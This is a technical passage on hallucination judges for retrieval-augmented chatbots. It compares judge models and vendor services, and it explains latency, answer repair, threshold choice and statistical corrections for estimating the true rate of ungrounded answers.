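HalluGuard matches MiniCheck-7B on RAGTruth at about half the size. It correctly rejected 984 of 1,266 ungrounded claims and accepted 13,649 of 15,045 grounded ones. But HalluGuard is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, which already scored 83.7% on RAGTruth, so fine-tuning added only 0.3 points. Fine-tuning helped more on other datasets, adding 11.2 points on claims from Wikipedia and 8.8 on statements by search engines, but it lowered the score on one set of news summaries by 3.8 points.

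Differences near the top of the ranking mean little. Hobbs and Hinson estimate that their own score is uncertain by about a point either way, and the five best published systems are within one point of each other. The test labels are also public, so any of these models may have seen them in training.

GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson built and sell, combines two decision models with a general one and accepts evidence against a claim only when two of the models agree. It scores 79.5%, about two points higher than either decision model alone. On a sample of 2,992 claims, however, the full system scored 80.0% and the general model alone scored 79.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

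Balanced accuracy can also hide a judge's bias toward passing or rejecting claims. One of the two decision models passed 89% of grounded claims but rejected only 67% of ungrounded ones. It rejected only 21 of 57 ungrounded summaries of full-length news articles. Many of these summaries had a single wrong detail. The combined system rejected 33 of the 57, partly because it read each summary one sentence at a time.

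*SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of judge on whole answers. It reports AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a random good case above a random bad one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The first three columns cover the parts of RAGTruth, and the last covers answers that Qwen3-4B wrote to questions from another dataset, SQuAD 2.0.

| Judge | Questions | Summaries | Text from data | SQuAD 2.0 |
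|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.934 | 0.870 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompted | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.868 | 0.846 |
| Best probe on Qwen3-4B | 0.880 | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.784 |
| DeBERTa encoder, trained | 0.816 | 0.630 | 0.490 | 0.777 |
| ModernBERT encoder, trained | 0.802 | 0.622 | 0.796 | 0.737 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 0.761 | 0.642 | 0.790 | 0.636 |

Qwen3-4B ranked last or near last in every column before training and first in every column after it. However, all the trained judges had learned from labelled answers of the same kind as the test, and GPT-5.4-mini had not. Encoders can also score higher than these did. Rathmayr and colleagues tested the larger version of LettuceDetect, also an encoder trained on RAGTruth, and it scored 0.855, 0.746 and 0.897 on the same three parts.

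The untrained Qwen3-4B does badly here, although it scored 83.7% in the other test. The two tests use different measures and different tasks. In the other test, Bergeron and colleagues gave the model one claim at a time, with a prompt written for the purpose, and let it reason first. Reasoning makes a large difference to models of this size. Without it, HalluGuard's score on RAGTruth fell by about 22 points.

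Rathmayr and colleagues tested whether a model's hidden states hold information that its verdicts leave out. They used four observer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Probes on the hidden states scored 0.879 to 0.894 on RAGTruth. When asked directly whether any part of the answer was unsupported, the same models scored 0.418 to 0.728. For every model, the probe outscored the verdict by at least 0.166.

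This doesn't show that probes are generally better than verdicts. The researchers used a single prompt without adjusting it to any model, and one model scored worse than chance with it, so a better prompt might have closed some of the gap. The probes had also been trained on 15,090 labelled answers, while the prompted models had been given none. In SIRIN, after Qwen3-4B was trained on labelled answers, its verdicts beat the best probes on its hidden states by 0.055 to 0.090 on RAGTruth. The hidden states of a small model that hasn't been trained for this task apparently contain more information about whether an answer is supported than its verdicts do, and a developer with enough labels can recover that information by training either a probe or the model itself.

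A probe and a tagger also make different mistakes. Rathmayr and colleagues' best probe did better than LettuceDetect on summaries but worse on text from structured data. Averaging the two scores raised AUROC to 0.924, from 0.894 for the probe alone and 0.864 for LettuceDetect.

All three figures somewhat overstate the judges' accuracy, because they pool answers from six models with very different error rates. A judge can raise its score simply by giving lower marks to the weaker models' answers. On GPT-4's answers alone, the probe scored 0.811, LettuceDetect scored 0.767, and averaging their outputs scored 0.872. A company usually runs one answering model, so these lower figures are the better guide.

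### Why a small judge can keep up

A groundedness judge needs little outside knowledge, because the facts it needs are in the context, and it can often reach a verdict just by reading the text. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared Jev, a decision model, with sixteen other judges on several kinds of evaluation. Jev came within three points of GPT-6 where reading the text was enough, but fell behind in areas such as mathematics, code and logic, where the verdict had to be worked out. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter decision model against text-generating models of the same size, and attributes its remaining weakness in judging correctness to a lack of reasoning, not to its size.

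Accuracy seems to stop improving with model size fairly early. On LLM-AggreFact, Llama 3.1 scores 70.3% with 8 billion parameters, 75.1% with 70 billion and 74.4% with 405 billion. The 405-billion model generated the training data for MiniCheck-7B, which then outscored it by three points. One likely reason is that it's easier to write a false claim on purpose than to spot one that someone else wrote.

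Training also teaches a judge how annotators distinguish fair inferences from unsupported ones, whereas a prompted model has only a few sentences of instructions to go on. On RAGTruth, the prompted GPT-4-turbo flagged 98% of the ungrounded answers, but only 47% of the answers it flagged were ungrounded. Given how common ungrounded answers are in that test, it must also have flagged about three in five of the grounded ones. In Google's test, described earlier, GPT-4o with a different prompt made the opposite error, passing nearly everything. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports that replacing a general question with one about faithfulness to the source raised Jev's AUROC on RAGTruth from 0.788 to 0.880.

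*LettuceDetect* (2025) reports an F1 score of 79.2 on RAGTruth for a tagger of under 400 million parameters, compared with 63.4 for prompted GPT-4-turbo. Some of that advantage comes from the tagger having learned the test's conventions. Rathmayr and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their probes. Their training and test answers follow the same annotation rules, so it is unclear from a good score whether a probe has learned groundedness or only those rules. A similar doubt applies to ThinknCheck, which scores 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact with only 1 billion parameters, because Rao and colleagues trained it on that benchmark's development claims.

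### Unfamiliar domains, long contexts and other languages

Code is hard to assess for judges trained on prose. In Kovács and colleagues' benchmark, half of the coding answers contain a planted error. MiniCheck-7B flagged every answer. The newer Granite Guardian 4.1 flagged 90% of the faulty answers, and its precision implies that it also flagged about four in five of the correct ones. A correct answer to a coding request is mostly new code, which isn't in the context. These judges treated the new code as unsupported instead of checking whether it followed from the request and the existing program.

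Large prompted models had the same problem. The best of them, with 550 billion parameters, reached an F1 score of 0.22 at marking the faulty characters. Kovács and colleagues' own model, with 2 billion parameters, reached 0.60 after training on the same kind of edits in other projects. Larger size therefore did not make up for the lack of training on the task, and the small model did well only on the kind of material it had been trained on.

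Rao and colleagues found similar limits in science and arithmetic. On claims about scientific papers, MiniCheck-7B scored 50.0%, no better than guessing, and ThinknCheck scored 64.7%. They also turned school mathematics problems into claims, half with the right result and half with a plausible wrong one. MiniCheck-7B scored 51.3% on these and ThinknCheck 52.2%. Adding 398 arithmetic examples and 614 scientific ones to ThinknCheck's training raised its arithmetic score only to 61.0%. The shop's judge must do this kind of calculation when it counts 30 days from 3 March.

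A change of subject doesn't always lower accuracy this much. Belyi and colleagues trained one version of Luna only on general-knowledge and biomedical questions, and compared it with a version trained on every domain. The restricted version scored 0.74 against 0.76 on customer support and 0.79 against 0.78 on legal contracts. On finance, where many answers depend on calculations from tables, it scored 0.64 against 0.82. The type of reasoning seems to matter more than the vocabulary. The type of text also matters. On a different benchmark, HaluEval, Rathmayr and colleagues' probes still scored 0.84 to 0.94 on questions but fell to between 0.64 and 0.70 on summaries, even though they had been trained on summarization.

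RAGTruth doesn't show how well judges handle long documents, because its longest test input has fewer than 3,000 tokens. Belyi and colleagues tested judges with complete legal contracts as contexts. Luna's performance was 13% lower on contexts of 5,000 to 16,000 tokens than on shorter ones, and 32% lower on contexts over 16,000 tokens, although they had only 78 of those. Judges built on GPT-3.5 failed completely past 16,000 tokens because that was the model's input limit. Newer judges accept longer inputs but still do worse on longer documents. One of the decision models that Hobbs and Hinson tested scored 80.2% with sources under 200 words and 74.7% with sources of 800 words or more, although the mix of datasets also changed with length.

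Most of the evidence is in English. Bergeron et al., Parchiev et al. and Rathmayr et al. trained and tested their judges only on English. Kovács et al. also report results in 14 languages. They score how much the words marked by the judge overlap with those marked by annotators, where 1 is a perfect match. Their 2-billion-parameter model averaged 0.69 across all 14 languages and scored 0.72 in English, while a prompted 32-billion-parameter model averaged 0.38. The smaller model was trained on examples in all 14 languages, so these scores don't show how well it would do in other languages.

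## Running the check on live traffic

A judge can check the shop assistant's answer about the boots before the customer sees any of it, while it appears on the screen, or hours later as part of a sample. A later check can take more time, but the shop can do less about an answer that fails.

### Before the customer sees the answer

If the system holds the answer back until the verdict arrives, it can still block a failed answer and show a standard message, add a warning, have the model write a new answer, repair the faulty part, or let the answer through and log the failure. But the customer has to wait for the judge as well as for the answer.

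RAG systems are often slow to answer even without a judge. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) timed three commercial RAG products, which took a median of 7 to 12 seconds to answer, compared with 3 seconds for a model without retrieval. *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a target of 95% of answers within 5 seconds. A system that always fetched 20 passages met that limit for only 30% of questions, while a method that varied the number of passages reached 95%. A system this close to its limit has little time left to run a judge.

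Small judges take little time to run. Rathmayr and colleagues timed theirs on the RAGTruth test answers, using one A100 (a data-centre graphics processor). The two sizes of LettuceDetect took 53 and 81 milliseconds per answer on average. The probes took from 60 milliseconds with the smallest observer model to 198 with the largest, and nearly all of that time went to processing the text with the observer model. The most accurate combination, a tagger and the largest probe run in parallel, takes at least 198 milliseconds.

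Large prompted judges can take longer to check an answer than the model took to generate it. OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* describes a check that searches a company's document store for evidence and then gives a verdict. On 300 statements about Microsoft, Oracle and Ford, the median time was 7 seconds with GPT-4.1 mini and 34 seconds with GPT-5. One request in twenty took more than 43 seconds with GPT-4.1 mini and nearly nine minutes with GPT-5. GPT-5 was no more accurate, with an AUROC of 0.854 against 0.876 for GPT-4.1 mini. Both models date from 2025, so current ones may be faster. Leaving out the written explanation reduced the median time by 40% on average without making the check less accurate.

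Developers also have to decide what happens when the judge fails. If the judge returns a verdict that the software can't read, OpenAI's check records the answer as not flagged. Unreadable verdicts would then look like grounded answers unless someone read the error messages.

### While the answer streams

Many chatbots stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it. Streaming makes the wait feel shorter, but a judge that needs the whole answer can check it only after the user has seen it. By default, the software described in OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* shows nothing until every check has finished. With streaming switched on, the checks run while the text appears, so a bad passage may show briefly before a check stops it.

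AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for checking an answer as it streams. In synchronous mode, the service holds back each piece of the answer until it has checked it. In asynchronous mode, it shows each piece immediately, checks it in the background and blocks whatever follows a failed piece. By then, the customer may already have read the failed piece, such as a claim that return postage is free. The shop can cut off the rest or add a correction, but a new answer would have to replace text already on the screen.

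The size of the pieces matters too. According to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), the check runs every 50 characters by default, and a larger interval means fewer calls. Fifty characters is often less than a sentence. If the shop's assistant writes "You can return the boots until 2 April if they are unworn", the first 50 characters stop just before "unworn", so a judge given only those characters would check the claim without its condition.

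### Afterwards, on a sample

The judge can take minutes if it runs after the answer has gone out, because nobody is waiting for the verdict. The shop can also save money by checking only some of its answers. *Token-Level Truth*, from vLLM, an open-source project that makes software for running language models, estimates that GPT-4 costs one to three cents per request as a judge. At that price, checking 100,000 answers a month would cost $1,000 to $3,000, and checking a random 2% of them would cost $20 to $60.

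*AIハルシネーション検知 実務ガイド* (小薗井, 2026), a practical guide in Japanese, recommends using both kinds of check. A small model that takes less than 100 milliseconds compares every answer with its context in real time, alongside simple rules that take almost no computation, such as flagging any number missing from the context. A sample of answers also goes through slower methods, such as using a large judge or asking the model the same question several times to see whether its answers agree. The sampled check can't stop an individual answer, but it can show whether the rate of ungrounded answers has risen since last week. If it has, the shop can correct its prompt or its retrieval, and perhaps write to the customers affected.

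### HaluGate, a cascade of three small models

A cascade first runs a check that takes little compute and uses more demanding ones only where needed. HaluGate, which vLLM released in December 2025, is a cascade of three encoders that run on an ordinary processor. It checks an answer against the output of any software tool that the answering model called. In vLLM's example, a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built. The tool returns 1887–1889 and a height of 330 metres, but the model answers that the tower dates from 1950 and is 500 metres tall.

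The first encoder uses only the user's prompt to classify the request as factual or creative. "When was Einstein born?" is factual, but HaluGate treats a request for a poem as creative and doesn't check the response. The encoder classified 96.4% of its validation prompts correctly. If it misclassifies a factual question as creative, no later step can catch an error in the answer. If the question is factual but no tool has supplied any text, HaluGate has nothing to compare the answer with and labels it unverified.

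The second encoder is a token tagger modelled on LettuceDetect. It marks answer tokens that the context doesn't appear to support, keeps those with a confidence of at least 0.8, and joins neighbouring ones into spans. Here the spans are "1950" and "500 meters".

The third encoder is an entailment model, which compares each span with the context. A contradiction gets a severity of 4 and a merely unsupported span gets 2. If the model finds that the context supports the span, HaluGate drops the span as a false alarm. The tagger needs this check because about a third of its flags are wrong. On its own, it also misses nearly half of the unsupported material. vLLM also tried to train a single model to find the errors and sort them by type, but that model's F1 score was only 21.7%.

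The entailment model can remove false alarms but can't recover what the tagger missed, so the full cascade catches no more than the tagger does. vLLM gives accuracy figures for the classifier and the tagger but not for all three models together.

The times below are in milliseconds.

| Step | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the prompt | 12 | 28 |
| Extract the tool's output | 1 | 3 |
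| Tag the answer | 45 | 89 |
| Explain a span | 18 | 42 |
| Total | 76 | 162 |

The totals are the sums of the rows. The check takes longer when an answer has several suspect spans, since the entailment model runs once for each, and when the context is long. vLLM reports that tagging takes about 125 milliseconds for 4,000 tokens and 365 for 16,000, so the 76 milliseconds must refer to shorter contexts. The check still takes much less time than the 5 to 30 seconds vLLM allows for writing an answer.

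The classifier saves less than vLLM suggests. If 35% of prompts need no check, as vLLM estimates, the classifier would lower the average for 4,000-token contexts from 125 milliseconds to about 93, a saving of about a quarter. vLLM reports an "efficiency gain" of 72.2%.

When an answer fails the check, HaluGate can block it, insert a warning into it, log the result, or pass the answer on with machine-readable findings attached. With the last option, the shop's website could block contradictions and put only a small notice next to unsupported claims.

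Zimmerman, Tredup and colleagues (2024) had earlier adapted small encoders to customer service in *Two-tiered Encoder-based Hallucination Detection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Wild*, training and testing them on conversations from four large brands. They objected that existing methods ignored latency and couldn't handle small talk and questions, which contain nothing to verify.

Shortening the context saves time, but a judge that can't see all the evidence may let errors through rather than flag too much. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Fast and Faithful*, a follow-up from the vLLM project. They built a tagger that reads up to 32,000 tokens and tested it on 337 answers about documents averaging 17,500 tokens. Half of the answers contained planted errors. The tagger found 55% of the errors, while a model limited to 8,000 tokens found 6%.

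The long-context tagger is also fast. In batches of eight, it needed 2.1 milliseconds for a text of 512 tokens and 63 milliseconds for one of 24,000. A single short text took about 16 milliseconds, which matters because live requests don't always arrive in batches. When Liu and colleagues stopped the model after 16 of its 22 layers, it kept 97% of its F1 score and took 47 milliseconds instead of 63 on the longest texts. Stopping after six layers halved the score.

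### Amazon Bedrock

A company that doesn't want to run its own judge can rent one. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for running language models, includes a check that scores each response separately for grounding and relevance. In the AWS documentation example mentioned earlier, the source text gives the capitals of the UK and Japan, and the user asks for Japan's.

| Response | Grounding | Relevance |
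|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Japan is Tokyo." | High | High |
| "The capital of Japan is London." | Low | High |
| "The capital of UK is London." | High | Low |
| "It is raining outside." | Low | Low |

A response that names the wrong capital gets a low grounding score, and a true statement about the wrong country gets a low relevance score. In another example, a bank's source text lists a 23.99% charge for late credit card payments, but the response gives 23.99% as the card's transaction charge. AWS classes this response as ungrounded, though a simple rule that only checked whether each number appeared in the context would have passed it.

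The customer sets a threshold from 0 to 0.99 for each score. Bedrock doesn't accept a threshold of 1, because that would block everything. If a response scores below either threshold, Bedrock can replace it with a message the customer wrote, or return the finding and leave the response unchanged. The source text can have up to 100,000 characters, the query 1,000 and the response 5,000.

When a response is streamed, Bedrock scores the relevance of each piece separately and counts the whole response as relevant if any one piece is. It therefore can't mark a response as irrelevant until the last piece has arrived, and by then the user may have read all of it.

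The check has two tiers, Classic and Standard. Classic is strict and lowers the score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. It would mark down the shop's assistant for working out 2 April from the 30-day rule, and AWS does not support it for conversations. Standard allows for reasoning and conversation, scores different wordings of the same answer more consistently, and covers more languages than Classic's English, French and Spanish. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* recommends Standard to customers whose strict check blocks too many valid responses.

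Standard requires the customer to let Bedrock process requests in other regions, which may be a problem for companies that must keep their data in one country. The two tiers can also score the same response differently, so a customer who changes tier has to test the thresholds again. Classic is the default, and a customer on Standard who updates the settings without naming the tier goes back to Classic.

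AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* lists a price of about €0.17 per 1,000 text units for its European Sovereign Cloud. A text unit is up to 1,000 characters, and AWS counts the source, query and response together. A check on 10,000 characters would cost about €0.0017, and one at the maximum length about €0.018. Since the source is usually much longer than the answer, retrieving fewer passages also reduces the cost of the check.

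### Azure

Microsoft's check, part of its Azure cloud service, has two modes. The fast mode ("non-reasoning") returns only a verdict of grounded or ungrounded, and Microsoft recommends it for live applications. The reasoning mode also explains which parts of the answer failed and why, and Microsoft recommends it for development and debugging. To use this mode, customers have to connect an OpenAI model from their own Azure account, according to Microsoft's 2024 instructions. Customers can specify whether the text is medical or general, and whether it is a summary or an answer to a question.

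According to Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, the groundedness check accepts up to 55,000 characters for the sources and 7,500 for the text and query. The service handles up to 50 requests per second and supports only English. Microsoft still labels the check a preview.

Azure can also correct an answer that fails the check, though this feature is in preview too. In one example, a summary calls a patient Kevin, and the service changes the name to Jane to match the source. In another, it changes the date of the Battle of Hastings from 1065 to 1066. Both corrections copy the source, as does the interest rate correction described earlier, so they can repeat its errors. When Microsoft launched the feature, The Decoder reported the company's caveat that it brings answers closer to the source documents but doesn't guarantee that they are accurate.

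### Repairing a failed answer

Azure's correction is one form of repair. In general, either a model rewrites the answer using the judge's finding, or software removes the claims that failed. Both give the customer something more useful than an error message.

Rewriting the whole answer can double the wait. Suppose the shop wants 95% of its answers to arrive within 5 seconds and the judge rejects 10% of them. At least half of the rejected answers must then be written, checked and rewritten within 5 seconds. The cost is easier to manage because most answers need no repair. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), a check flagged 17% of answers, and correcting only those raised the total cost to about 1.75 times that of plain generation. Writing eight answers to every question and choosing the best one cost about eight times as much as plain generation.

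Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared three ways of repairing an answer. They took 916 RAGTruth answers that a trained judge had flagged and split them into 7,926 claims. A second model, Qwen-2.5-32B, rated 3,014 of these claims more likely unsupported than supported. The researchers deleted each of those claims, replaced it with a similar passage from the source, or had a model rewrite it. They rejected a replacement or rewrite if it contained a number, date or name that wasn't in the source, or if it failed a second check. When they rejected a rewrite, they tried a passage from the source instead, and if that failed too, they deleted the claim.

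One claim was that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the possible prison term but not the date. Deleting the claim removed both, while rewriting it produced "She could face 15 years in prison."

Three models then judged the repaired answers. The table gives the share of text that remained and the share of answers in which each judge still found something ungrounded.

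| | Original | Delete | Replace | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text kept | 100% | 64% | 75% | 80% |
| Failed by Qwen-2.5-32B | 94% | 54% | 62% | 65% |
| Failed by Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 65% | 69% | 71% |
| Failed by Gemma 2 27B | 99% | 95% | 96% | 98% |

All three judges ranked the methods in the same order. Deletion removed the most ungrounded material and also the most text. The size of the benefit is much less certain, since deletion lowered the failure rate by 39 points according to Qwen-2.5-32B and by 4 according to another judge. The 39-point figure is probably too favourable, because Qwen-2.5-32B had also picked the claims to repair.

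The repairs also changed, and may have damaged, good answers. Human annotators had found nothing wrong with 176 of the 916 answers, but the system edited 83.5% of these, and deletion removed a quarter of their text on average. The model that picked the claims caused this by flagging too many. It found 86% of the claims that annotators had marked, but three out of every five claims it flagged were ones they had left unmarked. The three judges also failed most of the 176 answers before any repair, so some of the apparent improvement comes from removing text that no annotator had objected to.

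Keeping more text doesn't always mean keeping more information. In a restaurant description, the replacement method swapped a claim about the ambiance for a source sentence calling the menu "too scattered and overwhelming". The new sentence was grounded and counted as kept text, but it was unrelated to the original claim. Mulakkayala and colleagues did not ask people which versions they found more useful. They warn that a system can reach any groundedness score by deleting enough of the answer.

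InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* (November 2026) describes a similar result. In a test of six ways to make a model's output more reliable, voting among several outputs and self-correction did not correct wrong records, but only held back doubtful ones.

Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, tested repair where the context is structured data instead of prose. A conventional program works out the best credit cards for a household, and a language model explains the choice. With each claim, the model must list the pieces of evidence, the names and the numbers that the claim relies on. VERITYGATE then applies four tests, which Gupta calls gates:

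1. The cited evidence exists.
2. The names are on the list of allowed names.
3. Each number exactly matches one in the data.
4. The evidence is of the right type, so that a comparison, for instance, cites a comparison.

These tests are simple look-ups, and checking a typical explanation with 14 claims took about 9 microseconds. If any claims fail, the model receives the specific errors and gets one chance to revise. The system then deletes any claims that still fail and shows the user the rest.

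The table gives the results for explanations written with the full data, before and after the revision.

| Model | Claims that passed | Passing claims per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 19.7% → 28.0% | 1.60 → 1.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.1% → 41.3% | 4.29 → 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% → 54.3% | 7.15 → 6.67 |

A higher share of claims passed after revision, although for Llama the difference could be due to chance. But Llama and Sonnet also gave the user fewer passing claims, apparently because they dropped claims they couldn't back up. For GPT-4o mini, both the share and the number of passing claims rose slightly, but the rise in number could be due to chance, and a quarter of its revised explanations had no passing claims. A second revision by Sonnet brought no clear improvement.

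Many of the failed claims were not false. After the revision, at least 97% of each model's failing claims failed the fourth test because they cited the wrong type of evidence. The third test rejected "2400.0" where the data had "2400.00", while people who compared such claims with the data accepted them. The tests can also pass claims they should reject, because they check only what the model lists, not the sentence the user reads. In one case the model had listed nothing for a claim, so VERITYGATE had nothing to check and passed it, though all three human raters rejected it. Gupta therefore warns companies not to present the label "verified" to users as a guarantee that the explanation is accurate.

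## What a pass or a fail means, given the judge's errors

Suppose the shoe shop's assistant gives 10,000 answers in a month, of which 800 (8%) are ungrounded. The judge's sensitivity is 80%, so it fails 640 of those 800. Its specificity is 90%, so it passes 8,280 of the 9,200 grounded answers and wrongly fails the other 920.

| | Ungrounded | Grounded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 640 | 920 | 1,560 |
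| Passed | 160 | 8,280 | 8,440 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

The judge is right about 89% of the answers, but only 41% of those it flags are ungrounded. Grounded answers are so much more common that wrongly flagging 10% of them produces more flags than correctly flagging 80% of the ungrounded ones. A shop that blocked every flagged answer would block 920 grounded answers to stop 640 ungrounded ones. A pass is more informative in this example, since only 1.9% of the passed answers are ungrounded, compared with 8% of answers before the check.

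Both figures depend on how common ungrounded answers are. The next table keeps the same judge and changes only that rate.

| Ungrounded answers | Answers flagged, of 10,000 | Ungrounded among flagged | Ungrounded among passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,070 | 7% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 1,140 | 14% | 0.5% |
| 8% | 1,560 | 41% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 2,400 | 67% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 89% | 18.2% |

If half the answers in a test set are ungrounded, nine in ten of the judge's flags will be right. On live traffic with a good answering model, most flags may be wrong. Flags also become less reliable as the assistant improves. If the shop cut its ungrounded answers from 8% to 2%, false alarms would rise from 59% to 86% of flags, and staff reviewing the flags might conclude that the judge had got worse.

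When ungrounded answers are rare, raising the judge's specificity increases the share of flags that are right more than raising its sensitivity does. If 8% of answers are ungrounded, raising specificity from 90% to 95% would make 58% of the flags right, while raising sensitivity from 80% to 90% would make only 44% right. But the same increase in sensitivity would halve the share of ungrounded answers among those that pass, which the increase in specificity would hardly change.

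### Errors add up over claims

These error rates are for whole answers. When one failed claim fails the answer, a judge that checks claims one by one wrongly flags a larger share of grounded answers than of grounded claims. With 98% specificity per claim and independent errors, it flags about 18% of fully grounded answers that contain ten claims (1 − 0.98¹⁰). It would need about 99% specificity per claim to match the example's 90% specificity on these answers.

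The judge's errors may well be correlated. A confusing returns page could make it fail several claims in the same answer, so the same number of errors would affect fewer answers. With a 2% error rate per claim, the judge could wrongly flag anywhere from 2% of ten-claim answers, if the errors always occur together, to 20%, if they never do.

Some judges accept fewer than 98% of grounded claims. HalluGuard accepted 90.7% of those in RAGTruth, and at that rate it would flag about 62% of fully grounded ten-claim answers if its errors were independent.

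### Choosing a threshold

If a judge returns a score, its sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold. At a higher threshold, the judge catches more ungrounded answers but also flags more grounded ones. Suppose the shop can choose between three settings, again with 800 ungrounded answers in 10,000.

| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Ungrounded answers passed | Grounded answers flagged |
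|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60% | 97% | 320 | 276 |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 160 | 920 |
| Strict | 90% | 75% | 80 | 2,300 |

Moving from the lenient to the middle setting stops 160 more ungrounded answers but flags 644 more grounded ones, about four false alarms for each additional ungrounded answer stopped. Moving from middle to strict adds about 17 false alarms for each. The middle setting is therefore the best of the three if one ungrounded answer does more harm than four false alarms but less than 17. The harm of a false alarm depends on what the shop does with flagged answers. Blocking an answer may lead to a phone call to customer service, while a small warning next to a correct sentence does little harm, so a shop that only warns can use a stricter threshold.

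Vendors can't choose the threshold for their customers. AWS suggests 0.7 only as a starting point for conversations and reasoning in its Standard tier. Google Cloud has a default of 0.6, but it only controls how strongly a passage must support a claim before the service cites it. In one of Google's examples, an answer correctly names the director of *Titanic* but wrongly includes Brad Pitt in the cast. Its overall support score is 0.54, so a chatbot that showed every answer scoring above 0.5 would show it.

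### Estimating the true rate of ungrounded answers

The shop may want to know how many of its answers are ungrounded, but the share that the judge flags is a poor estimate. In the first example the judge flags 15.6% of answers, almost twice the true 8%. If u is the true ungrounded rate and f the flagged rate, then

f = u × sensitivity + (1 − u) × (1 − specificity)

because the flags consist of the ungrounded answers that the judge catches and the grounded ones that it flags by mistake. Solving for u gives

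u = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example this is (0.156 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1), or 0.056 / 0.7, which returns 8%.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models used as judges. They point out that the uncorrected flagged rate can be too high or too low. With the shop's judge, it is too high when fewer than a third of answers are ungrounded and too low when more than a third are. The flagged rate also changes less than the true rate. If the true rate doubled from 8% to 16%, the flagged rate would rise only from 15.6% to 21.2%.

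To use the formula, the shop has to know its judge's sensitivity and specificity, so people have to label some answers by hand. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that allows for the limited number of labels. In one of their examples, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. But the corrected rate in that example is zero, and the method cuts off any part of the interval below zero. For the shop, 200 labels, split equally between grounded and ungrounded answers, would give a 95% interval from 0% to about 15%.

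The shop would do better to ignore the judge and label 200 answers picked at random, which would give an interval of roughly 4% to 12%. To get within two points of the true rate, it would need about 700 random labels this way, but about 2,500 if it used the labels only to correct the flagged rate. With a better judge, at 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the correction would need about a third as many labels as hand labelling alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judge models on votes about which of two chatbot answers was better, and none was accurate enough to beat hand labels alone. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

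The correction also lets the shop reuse its labels. If the assistant gives more ungrounded answers next month, the formula still works as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

A judge's error rates may well change if the answering model does. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judge models mark biology answers by two models as correct or incorrect. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. After a correction that used the same error rates for both models, Gemma was 33 points behind, and the confidence interval excluded zero. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, for which sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. This quantity is the denominator of the correction formula, so when it is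 small, the formula magnifies every error in the other figures.

Fiedler got better results with a method called PPI++, which starts from the hand labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

u = labelled rate + λ × (flagged rate in all traffic − flagged rate among labelled answers)

The method makes λ small when the judge is poor, so a bad judge does little damage. In the shop's case, λ would be about 0.39. Suppose 7% of 200 randomly chosen answers are ungrounded, and the judge flagged 13% of the 200 but 15.6% of all traffic. The sample then probably contained slightly too few bad answers, so the estimate rises to 7% + 0.39 × 2.6%, or 8%. Using the judge's flags along with the 200 labels would shrink the margin of error from about 3.8 points to 3.2. In the biology test, PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead as 14.9 points.

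PPI++ needs labelled answers from the model and traffic the shop wants to measure. Lee and colleagues show that a simpler method of the same family becomes biased when the labelled answers have a different error rate from the new ones. So the shop should use PPI++ if it can label a fresh random sample each time, and the older formula if it has to reuse labels and has reason to think the judge's error rates are stable.

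Fiedler says anyone reporting such a rate should state whether it is raw or corrected, how many labels there were and which models they came from, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals. If the judge is poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than picking the method that gives the most favourable number. *Mycelium* (2026), a meta-study of hallucination detection, also recommends reporting the rule that turns smaller verdicts into a final score.

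### What a conformal guarantee promises

A developer can also start from an acceptable error rate and work out the threshold using a statistical method called conformal prediction. Suppose the shop is willing to miss 5% of ungrounded answers. Its staff collect 99 ungrounded answers and have the judge score them. The shop then passes only answers that score higher than the fifth-highest of the 99. If the next ungrounded answer is of the same kind as the 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five and passing.

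*CARE* (2026), which applies the method to medical summaries, gives a more general rule. Each of n labelled examples has a loss L between 0 and 1, and the developer picks the most permissive setting for which

(L₁ + … + Lₙ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the acceptable average loss. In the shop's case a missed answer has a loss of 1, and four of the 99 would have passed, so the left side is (4 + 1) / 100, or 0.05.

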